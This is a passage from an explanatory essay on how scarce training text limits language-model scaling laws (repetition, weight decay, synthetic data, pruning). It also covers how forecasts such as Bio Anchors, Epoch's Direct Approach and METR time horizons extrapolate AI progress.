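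In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text more finely, by how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. So repetition helps least when models keep growing but the supply of text doesn't, which is the case forecasters care about.

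Too much repetition can make a model worse. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single epoch on the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single epoch. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional epoch did more damage than the one before. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best choice under the Chinchilla formula was to train a model with 700 million parameters for ten epochs. Under the paper's own formula, it was to train a model with 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs, and this model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 instead of 20.4.

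Stronger weight decay can prevent much of this damage. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights during training, much as the ridge penalty shrinks coefficients in the solvable model. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the standard setting cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and allowed unlimited compute. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger, the loss fell steadily with model size towards a limit of 3.43.

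The solvable model predicts a steady approach to a plateau when the ridge penalty is well tuned. When N is much larger than T, the loss in the simple formula exceeds its plateau by an amount proportional to 1/N, whatever α is. Kim and colleagues fitted an exponent of 1.02, which they noted was high compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla fit. The agreement with the predicted exponent of 1 is suggestive, but the fit has three constants and uses only four model sizes, and the corresponding exponent in the formula of Xu and colleagues is only 0.80.

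Other techniques lower the plateau itself. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several independently trained models, which lowered the limit from 3.43 to 3.27. They estimate that averaging many large models would match their standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. Xu and colleagues added a second training objective in which the model predicts text from a partly masked copy, and this had about the same effect as 1.3 times more data. If α = 0.1, multiplying the data by 5.17 lowers the plateau by 15%. That equals more than 50 years of growth in web text at 3% a year, but developers can make this gain only once. Both teams worked with a few hundred million tokens, roughly a millionth of the estimated stock, so the gain at full scale is an extrapolation.

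### Synthetic text

Text written by language models could enlarge T directly, if it counts as new data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is the largest test so far, covering more than 1,000 models. With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text. Models trained on mixtures that included newly generated textbooks showed patterns that theories of "model collapse" predict. Model collapse is the deterioration of models that learn from the output of other models.

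The source of the additional information helps explain these results. In the solvable model, an additional example lowers the plateau only if it exposes a direction that the existing examples didn't. A generator can supply such directions if it was trained on far more text than the student. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, students had 200 million tokens of real text, and the synthetic text came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on vastly more. The benefit of the synthetic text grew as the student grew from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At the frontier, the generator and the student are trained on the same stock of text, so the generator has no such advantage.

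The paper argues that rephrasing would probably help even then, given enough compute. This is plausible because real training leaves information in the text unused, which is also why a second epoch helps. But if so, synthetic text is a better way of repeating data, and it still has a limit. The paper also finds that beyond some point, a stronger generator doesn't increase the benefit. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* likewise found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data.

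### Choosing examples instead of sampling them

The derivation assumes that examples arrive at random. Most random examples repeat what the learner already knows, and the share that teaches it something new shrinks as training proceeds. The assumption doesn't hold when a developer selects the examples. Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that good pruning, which discards the less informative examples, can make error fall exponentially with dataset size instead of as a power law. Maloney and colleagues mention this result in their introduction.

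Selecting better examples would not by itself change the exponent in the solvable model. Each label there is an exact number that depends on all M directions, so n examples can determine at most n of them, however they are chosen. Even the best possible choice, which reveals the n largest directions, would lower the loss only by a constant factor. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues concerns classification, where an example far from the boundary between two classes teaches a trained learner almost nothing, so there is far more redundancy to remove.

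Pruning also can't add to the supply of data. Error falls exponentially with the number of examples the developer keeps, but keeping only the best ones requires a much larger pool to choose from. When that pool is already the entire stock of human text, pruning can still reduce the compute needed to learn from it.

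## How forecasters have used scaling theory, and the step from loss to capabilities

Forecasters who rely on scaling have mostly extended fitted curves and cited theory as support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the scaling literature in January 2023, three months after the solvable model appeared. In that review, *Scaling laws literature review*, Villalobos (2023) found the theory of Sharma and Kaplan, and the later work of Bahri and colleagues, most convincing. Both papers tie the scaling exponent to the dimension of the data. The review does not cite Maloney, Roberts and Sully. For practical work, Villalobos recommended formulas that fit the whole loss curve, including the bends where the power law begins and ends.

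None of the forecasts discussed below uses the solvable model either. But two of them, Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach, depend on scaling continuing for eleven or twelve orders of magnitude, and the model is meant to explain such scaling.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of transformative AI that became known as Bio Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the method. Cotra first estimated how much compute training such a system would take, using several analogies with biology. One anchor was the computing power of a human brain, and another was the total computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected how much "effective compute" developers would have each year, counting better algorithms as extra hardware. The forecast date is when this projected compute reaches the estimated requirement.

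The extrapolation is in the first step. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, about twelve orders of magnitude less than the requirement. Cotra had to assume that networks would keep improving over that whole range. She also needed to know how much data a brain-sized network would require, and the only evidence came from much smaller networks. The solvable model's rule that examples and features should grow together would be one way to estimate that amount, but it came two years later.

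Bio Anchors put transformative AI around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed was about 30% a year and later data showed was about 200%. With smaller errors included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 years at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the forecast.

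The forecast's error came from its inputs, and scaling itself has held up so far. But this is only a partial test of the scaling law, because the law describes fixed methods and some of the growth in effective compute came from better algorithms. Physical training compute has grown about 3.6 times a year, or a little over three orders of magnitude in six years, and better algorithms supplied the rest.

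### The Direct Approach

Epoch's Direct Approach replaces the biological analogies with a measured loss curve. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start from the assumption that a model whose output nobody can tell from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert. They then turn Chinchilla's law into a compute requirement:

1. Subtract the irreducible loss from the predicted loss. If the irreducible loss equals the true entropy of the text, the remainder is the average evidence per token that a perfect judge gets about whether a person or the model wrote it.
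2. Work out how many tokens the judge needs. Starting from even odds, becoming 90% sure takes about 1.76 nats of evidence on average (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Chinchilla's reducible loss is roughly 0.25 nats per token, so a perfect judge needs about seven tokens.
3. Multiply by a "slowdown factor", because people are worse judges. Epoch's median guess is 53, which gives about 370 tokens for Chinchilla.
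4. Choose how long the model must remain convincing. Epoch based this on the length of a scientific paper, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens and therefore a median of about 21,000.
5. Run the scaling law backwards to find the compute that achieves this.

With the median guesses, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.0044 nats, or 1/56 of Chinchilla's. The original Chinchilla fit implies that reducible loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.154, so reaching that loss takes about 11.4 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used, or roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which presents the same line of reasoning, gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰.

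The fifth step assumes that the law holds far outside its measured range, as Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge. The result is sensitive to the exponent. A 2024 replication of the Chinchilla fit, by a team that included Besiroglu, implies a compute exponent of about 0.178. With everything else unchanged, this reduces the distance from 11.4 to 9.8 orders of magnitude, about a fortyfold difference in compute.

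The irreducible loss is a bigger problem because the target is only 0.0044 nats above the entropy of text. The forecaster has to know that entropy to within a few thousandths of a nat, and estimates of it differ by far more than that. If the latent space size M is finite, the fitted irreducible loss is also too low, so models would be closer to human text than the formula implies and the compute estimate would be too high.

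The supply of text is another constraint. Under the original fit, the optimal use of 10³⁵ FLOP requires about 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens, more than ten thousand times Epoch's central estimate of the public stock. An infinitely large model trained once on the whole stock would still have a reducible loss of about 0.036 nats, eight times the target. By the same arithmetic, it could fool a human judge for about 2,600 tokens, less than half the length of an average scientific paper. The formula is also unreliable here. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that it describes training on plentiful data in a single epoch, can't represent overfitting, and treats repeated examples as new.

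Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* converts the requirement into dates by adding projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. It gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57% chance that it arrives by 2030, although Epoch cautions that these aren't its authors' all-things-considered views. The research group Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the slowdown factor and the required length, and found that the median could be decades later.

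The median date hasn't passed, so nobody can score the forecast yet. An early arrival wouldn't refute the method, which gives only an upper bound, since a system can be competent without resembling a person, as Go programs are. An arrival in 2029 also wouldn't confirm that the loss curve holds for eleven orders of magnitude, because much of the forecast's effective compute comes from better algorithms.

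### What Roberts has said about progress

Dan Roberts, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the solvable model, suggested in an October 2024 interview that scaling laws come from the process that generates the data, provided the architecture isn't defective (Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*). This is close to the view in the paper. He also said that it is hard to translate the loss into capabilities.

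Roberts expected scaling to "terminate" within five years. He thought cost would probably be the first limit, and his reasons had nothing to do with the structure of data. He thought scaling might end in an economic utopia, a need for many new ideas, or another AI winter, though he called it scary to speculate. In his essay *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, he also asked what physical limits mean for extreme AI scenarios.

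In May 2025 Roberts, by then at OpenAI, gave a talk called *9 Years to AGI?* (Sequoia Capital, 2025). He prefaced his forecast by saying that predictions in AI are always wrong. A Chinese transcript, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), sets out his method. AI agents could then do tasks that took about an hour, and that length was doubling every seven months. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, and getting from one hour to eight years takes about 16 doublings, so Roberts projected that a model could discover general relativity in nine years.

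The arithmetic is correct if Einstein thought day and night, since 16 doublings of an hour come to about seven and a half years of continuous work. With 2,000 working hours a year, 14 doublings are enough, and the date moves from 2034 to 2033. The calculation doesn't use a scaling law for the loss.

Elsewhere in the talk, Roberts praised OpenAI for predicting GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. But he said that because of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, researchers had to rethink from scratch what it means to scale compute. These are Roberts's views, and there is no reason to attribute them to Maloney or Sully.

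### From loss to capabilities

Even if the loss curve continued exactly as predicted, a forecaster would still have to work out what a model with that loss could do. The solvable model gives some reason to doubt that loss is a reliable guide to capabilities. Its loss falls predictably even though its features are random and its data are Gaussian noise. Someone could generate noise with the same spectrum as the text of Wikipedia, train a network on it, and get a similar loss curve from a system with no useful abilities.

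The spectrum describes only how pairs of quantities vary together. Grammar, arithmetic and argument depend on far more than that, so the power law alone can't explain language models' abilities.

This seems right as a point about explanation, but forecasting only requires the loss to move together with abilities on the data that developers actually use. On real text it should, because abilities help a model predict the text. For example, a model that can't multiply and guesses evenly among the three-digit numbers has a loss of 6.8 nats on the answer to 17 × 23, while a model that can multiply has a loss near zero.

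In the same example, if such a sum comes up once in a million tokens, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by 0.000007 nats, too little to notice on the curve. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in whether they can multiply. Villalobos reported a related pattern in experiments on transfer between tasks. Training loss predicted performance on a new task fairly well when it resembled the training task, but not when the tasks were very different. In that case, details of the architecture and training settings mattered a great deal.

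Long tasks also complicate the step from loss to capabilities, because steady improvement on single steps can look like a sudden jump in what the model can do. If a task takes ten steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds on 35%, and at 99% on 90%.

Broad averages over many tasks have been steadier. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* This is what one would expect if compute grew exponentially and abilities had a stable relationship with it. But after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the index rose two to three times faster. A forecast based on the earlier relationship would have underestimated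 progress from then on, even with no break in the pretraining loss curve. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* expects general measures of performance to be relatively predictable "at least when predicting over short time horizons", a qualification that seems necessary.

### The trends forecasters now extend

Many forecasters now extrapolate a measure of ability directly instead of starting from the loss. The best known is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein of METR explained that researchers needed a measure that could show a trend over many years, because individual benchmarks don't last long enough.

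According to Wiblin, the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure their horizons precisely. Repeating Roberts's calculation with these figures gives about 12 more doublings and a date in 2030, four years earlier than his.

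Wiblin gives several reasons for caution. The tasks are mostly well-specified software work, which is what AI does best. The people who set the human times were new to the code, and someone familiar with it might need only a tenth of the time. And at the level where models have a 50% success rate, they never complete about a third of the tasks, however many times they try.

At the current rate, the tenfold correction delays any threshold by only about a year. Whether the trend carries over to messy work matters much more, because a longer time horizon on clean tasks might be very weak evidence of how well a model does such work.

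The pretraining loss curve would have implied slower growth than this. In the Direct Approach, the length over which a model stays convincing is inversely proportional to its reducible loss, so doubling that length takes about 90 times more effective compute. With effective compute growing 10.7 times a year, the length doubles every 23 months. The comparison is rough because imitating convincingly is different from completing tasks, but the gap between 23 months and four months is large. Much of it probably comes from sources of progress that the solvable model leaves out.

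One of these is reinforcement learning. In the solvable model, labelled examples come from a fixed distribution. In the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for coding, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check identifies the successes, and training makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. The attempts are the training data, so the data change as the model improves. No fixed spectrum sets the exponent, and the supply of human text is no longer the obvious limit. The supply of problems with checkable answers may matter more, which would help explain why progress has been fastest in software.

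The solvable model also leaves out compute at the time of use. It makes every prediction with a single weighted sum, so it can't spend longer on harder questions, as reasoning models do. In results Roberts showed in his talk, OpenAI's o1 did better on mathematics the longer it reasoned. Developers are putting more resources into compute at the time of use. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

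AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI. The solvable model takes the number of features and examples as given, and it doesn't predict how quickly developers can increase them or find better methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, when Tom Davidson added this kind of feedback to Bio Anchors in 2023, the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. Anthropic has said that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, but Wiblin notes that coding is only part of AI research and a shrinking share of the staff's work.

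Some forecasters use the time horizon to judge when this feedback will become strong. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would start seriously improving itself at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from 24 hours, it reaches a working month (about 170 hours) in just under a year, and three working months in about a year and a half. The threshold on METR's graph could be quite different, though, because the graph doesn't translate perfectly into real work.

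Expert opinion has been less steady than the measured trends. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Early in 2026 Wiblin explained why many experts had come to expect human-level AI later, just as opinion was swinging back toward earlier dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its faster pace throughout this period.
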